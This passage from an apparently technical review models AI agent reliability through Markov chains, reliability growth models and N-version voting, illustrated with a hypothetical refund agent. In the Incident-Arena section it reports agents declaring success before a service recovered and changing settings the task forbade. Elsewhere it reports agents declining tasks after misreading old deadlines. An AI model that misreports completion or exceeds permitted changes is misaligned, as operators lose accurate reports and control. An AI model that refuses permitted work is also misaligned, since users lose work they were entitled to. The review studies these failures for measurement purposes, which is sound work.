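- e marks the starting state with a 1 and every other state with a 0.
- I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

The term (I − Q)^(−1) gives the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends, and (I − Q^d) removes any visits after step d.

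Suppose the refund agent starts in a state called "checking", in which it reads orders and policies. At each step it has a 50% chance of checking something else, a 49% chance of moving to "deciding" and a 1% chance of making a fatal error. From "deciding", it has a 79% chance of finishing correctly, a 20% chance of going back to check and a 1% chance of a fatal error. So:

Q = [0.50, 0.49; 0.20, 0], r = [0; 0.79], e = [1, 0]

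The semicolons separate the rows. The expected number of visits is 2.49 for "checking" and 1.22 for "deciding". Multiplying 1.22 by 0.79 gives a 96.3% chance of eventual success. The chance falls to 94.4% if the shop cuts each conversation off after ten steps, and to 80.2% if it does so after five.

The hazard in this example is 1% at every step, so the chain has added only variation in the number of steps. But the chain also shows where an improvement would help most. Halving the error rate in "checking" raises eventual success by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for "deciding", because the agent visits "checking" about twice as often.

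TraceToChain applies two tests before it accepts a chain. The first, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the predicted and actual numbers of steps in successful runs. The second uses the Akaike information criterion, which weighs a model's fit to the data against its number of parameters, to check whether knowing the previous state as well as the present one improves the predictions. If it does, the agent's behaviour depends on its history and the simple chain is wrong. The second test is needed because when Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of runs that also depended on the previous state, all 15 passed the first test and failed the second.

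The main validation covered seven agent frameworks, with 400 runs each. For each framework, the researchers fitted a chain to half of the runs and compared its predictions with the other half. The predicted and observed values of R(d) differed by at most 5.3 percentage points, and every chain passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Some of the difference is random variation, since each test half contained only 200 runs. Even so, errors of several points are too large to support a claim that an agent fails on 0.5% of tasks.

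The larger problem is that the runs are synthetic. Tran-Truong and Le generated them from Markov chains designed to resemble the frameworks, then added noise. The validation therefore shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain from data that one generated, but not that real agents behave like Markov chains. They acknowledge this and leave tests on real runs from the repair benchmark SWE-bench and from tau-bench to future work. They also show that their chain takes the form of the Goel–Okumoto reliability growth model under certain limiting conditions, but this mathematical result doesn't show how real agents behave either.

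Pooling easy and hard tasks is likely to cause problems here as well, because a first-order chain doesn't use a run's history. A run that has already returned to "checking" six times is probably on a hard task, so its history helps predict what will happen next.

### What happens after an error

The repair rate c can make as much difference as the error rate, and it seems to be low for errors that produce no warning. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents made in simulated customer service and other tool-based tasks. In one case, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the system replied that the change had succeeded. The researchers restored the situation just after each error and had different models continue the task, in 5,760 runs with varying amounts of help.

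Without help, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 3%. A complete recovery meant fixing the error, leaving other protected data intact, finishing the task and, in the customer service tasks, telling the user about the error. Telling most models that they had made an error, or even where it was, made little difference. Giving GPT-6.1-sol repair instructions raised its rate to 27%.

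If an agent repaired only 16% of its errors, the 100-step task from the start of this section would succeed 43% of the time instead of 60.6%. However, 16% is not an estimate of c for ordinary work. The researchers could demonstrate a fix for only 57 of the 129 errors, and they left out failed tool calls, which agents may notice more easily. Most of the runs also continued from another model's mistake.

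A run can also pass the task's test with the error still in place. This happened in 40 of 84 successful runs on a benchmark of personal apps, and some of those runs left a duplicate payment.

Markov models built from visible steps can miss unrepaired errors. Two runs of the refund agent may both be writing a closing message to the customer, but one may have paid the refund twice. TraceToChain would put both in the same state, although one has already failed. An assessor could add separate states for runs that contain an unrepaired error, but would then need to know when each error happened, and the record may not show this if the error was silent.

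Errors can also make later errors more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate at later steps in models that answered without a separate reasoning stage. Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate through 100 turns when it reasoned first. So the memoryless assumption may hold better for some models or model settings than for others.

Agents can also reach a correct state and then lose it. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, gave agents 20 tasks that involved repairing live business software. Ten combinations of model and agent software made 3,000 attempts, with an average of 68 steps each. A repair passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent had not changed anything off limits. The best configuration passed about 64% of the time. The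 researchers classified the 1,948 failures, many of which belong to more than one class:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| A fault, or the damage it had caused, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not last | 782 |
| The agent declared success before the service had recovered | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

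A constant hazard of about 1.5% per step, calculated by spreading these failures evenly over 68 steps, would misrepresent how the agents failed. They typically took their first correct action within about three minutes of starting, out of the hour allowed. In 1,638 attempts they carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those attempts failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the service did not recover in time, sometimes because the agent stopped while a queue was still clearing. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent made a further change. In 38 cases, for example, it fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

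Agents that made no further changes after the full fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. Some of that gap may exist because agents keep working when they can see that something is still wrong. But agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action also did better than those that took at least five minutes on 11 of the 12 tasks where Fu and colleagues could compare them.

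TraceToChain's formula cannot represent this pattern, because a run that reaches success stays there, so R(d) cannot fall as d increases. A better chain would include an unfinished state for "correct so far", from which the agent could either stop or spoil its work. The chance of failure would then depend on both the agent's judgement about when to stop and the number of steps it took.

The refund shop can avoid most of these difficulties by testing complete requests, which are short and plentiful. A company whose agent spends days on each task has far fewer complete tasks to test and more reason to extrapolate from short ones. If it does, its estimate of the failure rate depends heavily on the curve it chooses.

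## Forecasting from the record of failures and fixes: reliability growth models

Before the refund shop tests a finished agent, it will spend weeks finding failures and fixing them. A reliability growth model uses the record of that work to forecast how often the agent will fail. If these forecasts were accurate, the shop could estimate p from debugging it has to do anyway, and might not need thousands of extra tests.

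### Three growth models

The Jelinski–Moranda model is one of the earliest. It assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each one adds the same amount, φ, to the failure rate, and that developers remove one fault after every failure. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, gives the failure rate before the i-th failure as:

φ × (N − (i − 1))

Suppose the refund agent starts with 40 faults and φ is 0.005 failures per task. The failure rate is 0.2 per task at first, so the first failure comes after about five tasks. The rate falls to 0.1 after 20 fixes and 0.005 after 39, so the last fault takes about 200 tasks to appear. After the 40th fix, the rate is zero. To fit the model, the shop needs the number of tasks between successive failures.

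The Goel–Okumoto model replaces these steps with a smooth decline. The expected number of failures in the first t tasks is:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the expected number of faults that unlimited testing would reveal, and b is the rate at which testing reveals each one. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) gives the more general form a × F(t), where F(t) is the chance that testing has revealed a given fault by time t. Goel and Okumoto use an exponential distribution for F, so an undiscovered fault is as likely to appear on the next task as it was on the first. The failure rate at time t is the slope of the curve, abe^(−bt).

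According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the model requires the number of failures in each test period and the time each period ended. The shop then finds the values of a and b that make its record most probable. If it knows when each failure happened, the best-fitting curve matches both the total number of failures and their average time. For a given number of failures, the earlier they happen on average, the lower the estimate of remaining faults. If the average failure time is halfway through testing or later, the record shows no improvement and no finite value of a fits it best.

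The fitted curve gives a forecast. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) gives the chance of no failures between time T and time T + W as:

exp(−[m(T + W) − m(T)])

With a = 40 and b = 0.005, the model predicts that an average of 0.27 faults will remain after 1,000 tasks. By then the failure rate has fallen to 0.0013 per task, and the agent has a 90% chance of completing the next 100 tasks without a failure.

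The Musa–Okumoto model drops the fixed total:

m(t) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt)

λ₀ is the failure rate at the start, and θ controls how quickly the rate falls. If θ is 0.05, each expected failure lowers the rate by about 5%. Early fixes therefore help more than later ones, which makes sense if common faults show up first. The expected number of failures keeps growing for ever, although the failure rate still approaches zero. Musa measured t by how long the program had actually been running instead of by the calendar, so that a quiet week would not look like an improvement. For an agent, the number of tasks serves the same purpose.

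Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*, counts more than a hundred growth models. Most of the basic ones share these assumptions:

- Each failure comes from a separate fault that developers can identify.
- Developers repair the fault at once, and the repair adds no new faults.
- The tests resemble real use.
- Nothing else about the system changes.

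### How well the models predicted for ordinary software

A real project is debugged only once, so when a model's forecast is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model is bad or the result was chance. In *Software reliability*, Nagel and Skrivan (1982) got around this by repeating the debugging of the same program many times, and in *Software Reliability*, Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984) extended the experiment to more programs. The researchers gave programmers a specification, fed random inputs to each finished program and compared its output with that of an older program that people had used for some time. When the outputs differed, they recorded the error, corrected it and carried on. After a series of corrections, they restored the original program and began again with new random inputs, 50 times in all.

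Some errors appeared far more often than others. In one program from the second study, the most common error affected 39% of runs and the rarest about one run in 7,000. The first correction to that program cut its average failure rate from 39% to 2%, and the next four lowered it to 0.9%, 0.5%, 0.3% and then 0.2%. The Jelinski–Moranda model gives every fault the same rate, and Nagel and Skrivan concluded that such differences in error rates invalidate many popular models.

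In most of the programs, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly linearly with the number of corrections, so each correction cut the failure rate by a similar proportion. This fits the Musa–Okumoto model better than the other two. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking programs, reports the same pattern and similarly unequal failure rates across faults.

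Nagel and colleagues extended the straight line to predict the failure rate after the next correction, but the forecasts were mediocre. Only 8 of 15 fell within the 95% interval for the rate they then observed. The worst was 30 times too high because the next error happened to be much rarer than earlier ones. A deliberately cautious upper bound held in every case. The forecasts extended only one failure ahead and used up to 50 repetitions of each history, whereas a real project would have one.

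The second study also shows why tests have to resemble real use. When the researchers changed the mix of random inputs for one program, an error that had appeared in about 1% of runs never appeared.

Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) notes that two other groups repeated the experiment, which is very rare in software engineering. According to Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models*, there is still too little data to tell whether any growth model consistently predicts better than the rest, and nearly all of it comes from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s.

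The National Research Council concluded in 2015 that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development. Its main reason was that repairs sometimes add defects, so reliability does not rise steadily. It also noted that many teams work until their software passes every automated test, which leaves no failures to fit a model to. *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) was more positive and argued that predictions could increase trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software, but it combined those predictions with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing.

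### Failures that no fix removes

One program in the Boeing experiments had a single known error. After the researchers corrected it, the program handled 25,000 more random inputs without a failure. An agent may never become that reliable. Because it samples its words partly at random, it can fail one task in a hundred without any particular defect causing the failures.

Suppose the refund agent has 40 removable faults with b = 0.005, as before, and also fails at random on 1% of tasks. Its failure rate after t tasks is:

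0.2 × e^(−0.005t) + 0.01

After 1,000 tasks, the total failure rate is 0.0113 failures per task, with 0.0013 from the removable faults and 0.01 from the random failures. The Goel–Okumoto model has no constant term, so it forecasts that the failure rate will decline to zero. Even if the shop knew the correct a and b for the removable faults, it would estimate a 90% chance of completing the next 100 tasks without a failure, when the true chance is 33%.

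In practice the shop would not know which failures were random, so it would fit the model to all of them. In 1,000 tasks it would see about 50 failures on average, 40 from faults and 10 at random. The table shows the two smooth models' forecasts when fitted to that average record.

| | Failure rate after 1,000 tasks | Failures in the next 1,000 tasks | Failure rate after 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
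| Actual agent | 1.1% | 10.3 | 1.0% |
| Goel–Okumoto forecast | 0.5% | 1.5 | Almost zero |
| Musa–Okumoto forecast | 1.6% | 11.5 | 0.2% |

The Musa–Okumoto forecast does well for the next thousand tasks because its slow decline resembles a constant rate for a while. By 10,000 tasks it is too low by a factor of about six. Tian suggests fitting several models and using the range of their estimates instead of a single one. Here the range would run from 1.5 to 11.5 failures, which is wide enough that the shop should doubt the forecasts.

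The obvious remedy is to add a constant:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) + ct

Tian lists one such model, the hybrid geometric Poisson model, in which the failure rate falls by a fixed proportion with each failure but never drops below a constant c. *Non-homogeneous space-time fractional Poisson processes* (2016) includes another model with a constant term, but the rest of its failure rate grows over time, which does not suit a system under repair.

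Estimating c is harder. Between the 500th task and the 1,000th, the shop would expect five random failures and three from removable faults. Eight failures are too few to show whether the curve is levelling off or still falling slowly as the shop finds rare faults. The difference matters because the shop can eventually remove rare faults but can't remove c by fixing one failure at a time.

Rerunning each failed task helps a little in separating repeatable faults from random failures. A fault in the code that issues payments will cause the same failure every time, while a purely random failure probably won't recur. But many agent failures are in between. If a task fails 20% of the time, it has a 51% chance of succeeding on all three of three reruns with no change to the agent. A developer who edits the prompt after the first failure and then sees three successes could easily believe that the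 edit worked.

This becomes a serious problem late in debugging. In the example, about 97% of the failures between the 1,000th and 2,000th tasks are random. If the shop edits the prompt after each one, nearly all of its edits respond to failures that had no specific cause, and each edit may break something else. It would do better to stop editing the prompt and count failures. Another 1,000 tasks would produce about 11, which puts the failure rate between 0.5% and 2%. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on assuming the shape of a curve.

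### The claimed link to an agent's Markov chain

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le give a theoretical reason to apply growth models to agents. They prove that the Goel–Okumoto curve is a limiting case of their Markov chain model of an agent's steps, and suggest that this explains when growth models are meaningful for records of agents' runs.

The proof uses a chain with a single unfinished state. At each step, the agent completes the task with probability μ, fails with probability ε, or carries on. The chance of success by step d is:

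R(d) = μ / (μ + ε) × [1 − (1 − μ − ε)^d]

When μ is small and ε is much smaller than μ, this is close to 1 − e^(−μd), which is the Goel–Okumoto curve with a = 1. For example, if μ is 0.05 and ε is 0.0005, the agent has a 63.9% chance of finishing correctly within 20 steps, and the curve gives 63.2%.

The algebra is correct, but the two curves measure different things. In the Goel–Okumoto model, t runs over a whole test campaign, developers keep changing the program, and m(t) counts the faults that testing has revealed. In the Markov chain, d counts the steps within one task, nobody repairs anything, and R(d) is the chance that the agent has finished. The curves look alike because both describe waiting for an event that is equally likely at every moment. Developers therefore can't infer how quickly they are finding faults from how quickly their agent finishes tasks.

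The proof also requires the agent's overall chance of failing to shrink to zero in the limit, but this is the quantity the shop is trying to estimate. It equals ε / (μ + ε), or about 1% in the example.

No published study seems to have fitted a growth model to a real agent's failure log. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) provides the most suitable log so far. It records 118 failures by AI agents working on a personal collection of documents and scripts, almost all within six weeks. Even this log would be hard to fit, because it gives the date of each failure but not the number of tasks the agents attempted, and 35 of the failures were found on a single day, when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran two full audits of the documentation. A growth model fitted to the dates would show the audits as a sudden collapse in reliability.

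### Whether fixes hold

Some agent failures do have a separable cause. *FIRE* (2026) describes an agent that writes a working server, confirms that it responds, and ends its turn. The server then shuts down along with the agent's session. The paper's main remedy is to have the surrounding code insert a short instruction when a run reaches a state that preceded earlier failures. But being interrupted may itself lead the agent to recheck and repair its work, whatever the instruction says, so the experiments separate the effect of the wording from that of the interruption. The shop faces the same difficulty when it judges its own fixes, because a useful change may work for reasons unrelated to the failure that prompted it.

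Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's log is one of the few records of what happens after a fix. In 39 of the 118 cases, a failure of the same kind happened again. In 8 cases none did for at least a week, and the other 71 were undecided, mostly because less than a week had passed. These counts don't show that 39 out of 47 fixes failed, because a recurrence counted immediately, while a success had to last seven days. Also, 57 of the fixes only corrected the document or record in question and did nothing to prevent similar mistakes.

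Out-of-date statements in the documentation were the largest group of recurring failures (13 of 39), followed by wrong facts stated by an agent (10). Each new automatic check stopped one kind of out-of-date statement, but a different kind appeared within one to nine days. The instructions and documents that an agent reads can become wrong when something else changes, even if nobody edits them. For example, if the refund agent's prompt quotes a 30-day return period and the shop changes its policy to 14 days, the agent has a new fault.

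Some fixes also caused new failures. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set up a program that fetched updates in the background to stop agents from editing old copies of files, but it sometimes changed files while an agent was working on them. A check that blocked dangerous commands also blocked a harmless edit that quoted one.

To test whether the fixes mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the files to their state before each of five past failures and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task, three times with the fix and three times without. The model declined one of the tasks every time. On three of the other four, the failure never occurred, with or without the fix. The remaining task was to add a new skill and update every count of skills in the documentation. The agent left wrong counts in all three runs without an automatic check, but when it had the check, it corrected them in both of the runs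 it finished.

A written rule was less effective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 greatly overestimated how long jobs would take in two of three runs without a rule against it in its instructions, and in two of three runs with one. Three runs per condition are too few to prove much, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a larger study in which turning written instructions into automatic checks raised compliance from 67% to 88%. For the refund shop, a limit in the payment code is more likely to hold than a sentence in the prompt asking the agent not to exceed it.

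*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) measured how often a fix breaks something else. It used public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents revise their own code after being shown a task they failed. Across 145 revisions, the new version solved the task it had been shown 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the other tasks its predecessor had failed. The revisions therefore showed no sign of being more likely to fix the failure that prompted them than any other. In the main run on software repair tasks, a typical revision repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Some of those changes must be random variation, since each version attempted each task only once.

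He then ran a more controlled experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that answered reasoning questions by following a short set of written instructions. He showed the model one of its wrong answers along with the correct one and had it rewrite the instructions. With the new instructions, the model got that question right 52% of the time and the other questions it had failed 27% of the time. But it also got 31% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. The overall score fell by 19 percentage points on average, and only 4 of 27 rewrites raised it.

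More than half of the broken answers had problems of form, such as running too long or ending in the wrong format, often because the model had rewritten the instruction on how to present an answer. More lenient scoring with a higher length limit reduced the average loss to about 10 points. In a second study, He prevented the model from changing the format instructions, and edits then broke only 5% to 7% of the correct answers. The gains on new questions came from instructions in which He had planted a bad rule, so many failures had one cause that an edit could remove.

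A small model is probably worse at editing its own instructions than the shop's developers would be, but the results still show why the assumption of perfect repair suits conventional code better than a prompt. Fixing one function of a billing program usually doesn't affect most of the others, but the agent reads its whole prompt on every task, so a sentence about gift cards can affect how it handles a request about a broken kettle.

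Growth models can allow for imperfect repair. One version that Tian lists is the Jelinski–Moranda model with an extra factor for the chance that a repair works. Suppose each repair removes its fault with probability r and adds v new faults on average. After i − 1 repairs, the expected failure rate is:

φ × (N − (r − v)(i − 1))

If r is 0.8 and v is 0.3, each repair reduces the number of faults by 0.5 on average. After 1,000 tasks, the agent with 40 initial faults would still have about 3.3, and the removable part of its failure rate would be 0.016 instead of 0.0013. If v is as large as r, the agent never improves. The shop can estimate r − v only by checking both the task that failed and tasks that used to succeed.

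### When the system changes during the record

Growth models also assume that developers change software only to fix faults, which is rarely true of online services. Yim studied seven years of outages in machine learning services with billions of users. Developers update such services daily or weekly and keep introducing new faults, so a model that assumes a fixed number of faults does not fit.

Yim reviewed growth models but did not test their forecasts. Yim instead compared four general methods of predicting the number of outages in the next month: repeating last month's figure, averaging recent months, taking a weighted sum of recent months (autoregression), and using TimesFM, a neural network already trained on many other time series. Over six years, the average error of TimesFM was only 1.3% smaller than that of a six-month average. In the last two years, when the number of outages varied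 less, the error of a nine-month average was 13% smaller than that of the best TimesFM setting.

Yim argues from a separate curve-fitting exercise that one-parameter growth models are too simple for these services. That objection does not apply to the Goel–Okumoto model, which has two parameters, but the objection to a fixed number of faults does. The outage data are also only loosely relevant to the refund shop, because an outage affects a whole service and Yim attributed only about 3% of outages in the last three years to machine learning problems. Still, the comparison suggests that a recent average is a reasonable forecast for a constantly changing service, and that more elaborate methods may add little.

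Replacing the model is a bigger change, because it can alter the outcome of every task at once. In OpenAI's replay study, many kinds of misbehaviour became much more or less common with GPT-5.4. A new model can also remove old failures. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's tests, two older Claude models used a forbidden punctuation mark in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never used it in 12. Fitting a single growth curve to data from before and after such a replacement would mistakenly count the improvement as a result of debugging.

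Other breaks are harder to see, such as the week-to-week changes within a release in the same study. Even a change in the agent's surroundings can matter. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's restored files contained old deadlines, and the agents read the current date from the computer's clock. Although neither the model nor its instructions had changed, the agents concluded that the deadlines were close and, following a rule about priorities, declined 7 of the 30 tasks.

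The shop can watch for silent changes by continuing to check a sample of completed tasks, but noticing one may take a long time. Suppose the failure rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%. In 2,000 tasks, the shop would expect 20 failures instead of 10. If it raises an alarm at 16 or more, it will detect the change 84% of the time, and it will raise a false alarm 5% of the time when the rate hasn't changed. With 1,000 refund requests a month, the shop would have to check every request for two months.

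### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Starting over after every change would be expensive, and some of the old evidence is still useful. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version made each rule necessary, keeping the task that exposed the failure, and running that task without the rule whenever the model changes. The 30 runs on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in computing. Rerunning old tasks shows which fixes are still needed but provides little evidence about new kinds of failure.

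For those, the shop can run both versions on the same sample of requests. The new version's failure rate equals the old one's, plus the share of tasks that only the new version fails, minus the share that only the old version fails. Because both versions run on the same easy and hard tasks, the comparison is more precise than one between separate samples. If the correlation between two runs of a task is 0.6, as in the earlier example, and is about the same across versions, the shop needs 40% as many tasks for the same precision.

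However, two runs of an unchanged agent will also differ. With a failure rate of 0.5% and the same correlation, they would disagree on about 4 tasks in 1,000, and about 2 of these would look like new failures. A developer who rejected every version with a new failure would therefore reject an unchanged agent 86% of the time. The developer can estimate how much disagreement to expect by running the old version twice.

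The shop can also give old tests less weight than new ones, a method statisticians call a *power prior*. Suppose the old version completed 3,000 tasks without a failure and the shop gives each one a tenth of the weight of a new test. The old record then counts as 300 failure-free tasks, and the shop needs about 2,700 more, instead of 2,995, to support a claim that p is below 0.1%. The shop has to justify the weight it chooses, which might be close to one after correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt and zero after switching to a new model from a different supplier. For changes in between, the best guide would be a history of how far the agent's failure rate moved after similar changes, which a shop with a new agent does not yet have.

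## Voting among separately written programs: the N-version experiments

N-version programming takes the majority output of several separately written programs, which is meant to make the system fail less often. If the programs failed independently, it would also make the failure rate easier to estimate, because an assessor could test each program to a modest standard and then calculate a much lower failure rate for the group.

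Suppose the refund shop needs a program that calculates how much it owes a customer, which the agent will call as a tool. Partial returns, discounts and gift cards complicate the calculation, so the shop asks three coding agents to write the program separately and pays any amount that at least two of the programs return. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one, which mostly limited this method to safety-critical systems. It adds that cheap code from language models has prompted new experiments.

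### What independence would give

Suppose each of three programs fails on a share p of inputs, independently of the others. The chance that a particular two fail while the third succeeds is p²(1 − p), and there are three ways to choose the two. All three fail with probability p³. The chance that a majority fails is therefore:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If programs fail independently and each fails 5% of the time, a majority vote among three programs fails 0.73% of the time, and a vote among five fails 0.12% of the time. If each program fails 0.5% of the time, a vote among three fails 0.0075% of the time, or on about one input in 13,000. To support that last figure by testing the group directly, the shop would need about 40,000 tests without a failure. It would need only 598 to show that a single program fails less than 0.5% of the time. If the programs do fail independently, the shop can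 therefore avoid most of the testing.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The program receives up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results into a decision.

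The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a trusted program.

Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. The students at one university had no contact with those at the other, yet programs from both failed on the same inputs.

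When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, one way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to test whether the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

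Programs can also fail together because of faults that look unrelated. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) investigated this pattern in the same 27 programs in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. If two programs mishandle the same difficult input in different ways, a vote between them still fails.

Voting did help, however. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that three programs voting by majority failed, on average, 19 times less often than a single program. Part of that gain came from one very bad program, which caused 9,656 of the 18,962 failures. Without it, the improvement was a factor of 11. These are averages, but a developer has only one group of programs, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were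 considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the students had not carried out real N-version programming, because they had no prescribed method and their programs had to pass only 200 acceptance tests. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' own experiments, although they conceded that the inputs in that experiment may have been chosen for difficulty. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the students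 had already done their own testing. Knight and Leveson also cited a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Testers may overlook the same awkward cases as the programmers.

Avizienis and a colleague, Michael Lyu, also pointed to their own later experiment, in which only one pair among 82 early faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the success of a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and that the critics had not reported this. They added that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms and so left the programmers little room to differ.

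Another objection was that a group fails only if the wrong programs give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed. That is reasonable for a missile interceptor but less so for the refund shop, which can pass a case to staff if its three programs give three different amounts. Knight and Leveson mention that Swedish railways do something similar, turning signals red if two programs disagree. The shop gets no such warning when two programs give the same wrong amount.

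*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) was the strongest reply to the critics. Its team, which included one of those critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, that team also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues found that, across six test conditions, a majority vote among three programs failed between 2 and 64 times less often than a single program.

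Both experiments used small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. Their critics could still be right that professionals would share fewer faults. But anyone who uses the 3p² − 2p³ formula has to show that the programs fail independently, and none of these experiments showed that.

### Why programmers who never meet make the same mistakes

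Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why such failures coincide. Imagine every program that developers might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x. If two teams work with no contact at all, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that arise in use, the chance that both fail is:

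E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value we would get if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance of the difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. A similar variance made repeated runs of one task less informative, because those runs shared the task's difficulty.

Suppose that each program has a failure probability of 0.01 on the 90% of inputs that are easy and 0.41 on the 10% that are hard. Its average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41, or 5%. A majority of three programs fails on 0.03% of the easy inputs and 36.6% of the hard ones. Overall, the majority fails on 3.7% of inputs, five times the 0.73% expected if the programs failed independently. Adding two more programs lowers the rate only to 3.3%.

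Although the teams in this example don't communicate, their programs' failures are dependent because one failure is evidence that the input is hard. If one program fails, there is an 82% chance that the input was hard, which raises the chance that a second program fails on it from 5% to 34%.

Eckhardt and Lee gave an example with far better programs, which failed on average once in 5,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When inputs varied plausibly in difficulty, reaching that rate took 17 programs. If more than half of programmers get an input wrong, adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail on it. When 60% get it wrong (θ = 0.6), the vote fails 65% of the time with three versions and 68% with five.

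Developers might do better by making the teams work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs from different development methods, such as different languages or design techniques. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance that a program from method A and one from method B both fail is:

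E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The variance has become a covariance, which is negative if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. The programs then do better than independent ones would. The table extends the earlier example to three methods, each with its own set of hard inputs.

| How difficulty is spread | One program fails | A majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
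| Every input is equally hard | 5% | 0.73% |
| The same 10% of inputs are hard for all three | 5% | 3.7% |
| A different 10% of inputs are hard for each | 5% | 0.27% |

There is no known method for achieving the result in the last row. The covariance is also hard to measure, because θ(x) is a proportion of many possible programs and developers normally write only one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same equation to a model that writes code and another that checks it, and proposes estimating their dependence from samples with known flaws. Coding agents make these measurements more practical because they can write dozens of versions for the price of a few.

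### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students. They used the original specification and paired each of 23 models, running in five agent systems, with each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 entry tests. Most of the others produced no usable program or one that crashed at once.

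On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

The most common mistake concerned the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

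The paper's counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, apparently because of this mistake. These inputs closely resemble the hard inputs in the worked example, since their θ is 18/48, or 0.375. The entry tests had little chance of revealing the problem, because with 419 such inputs in a million, 200 random tests would include one only 8% of the time.

Using different languages and agents did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems where both programs failed at least once. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, Python and Rust were too similar as methods to make different inputs hard.

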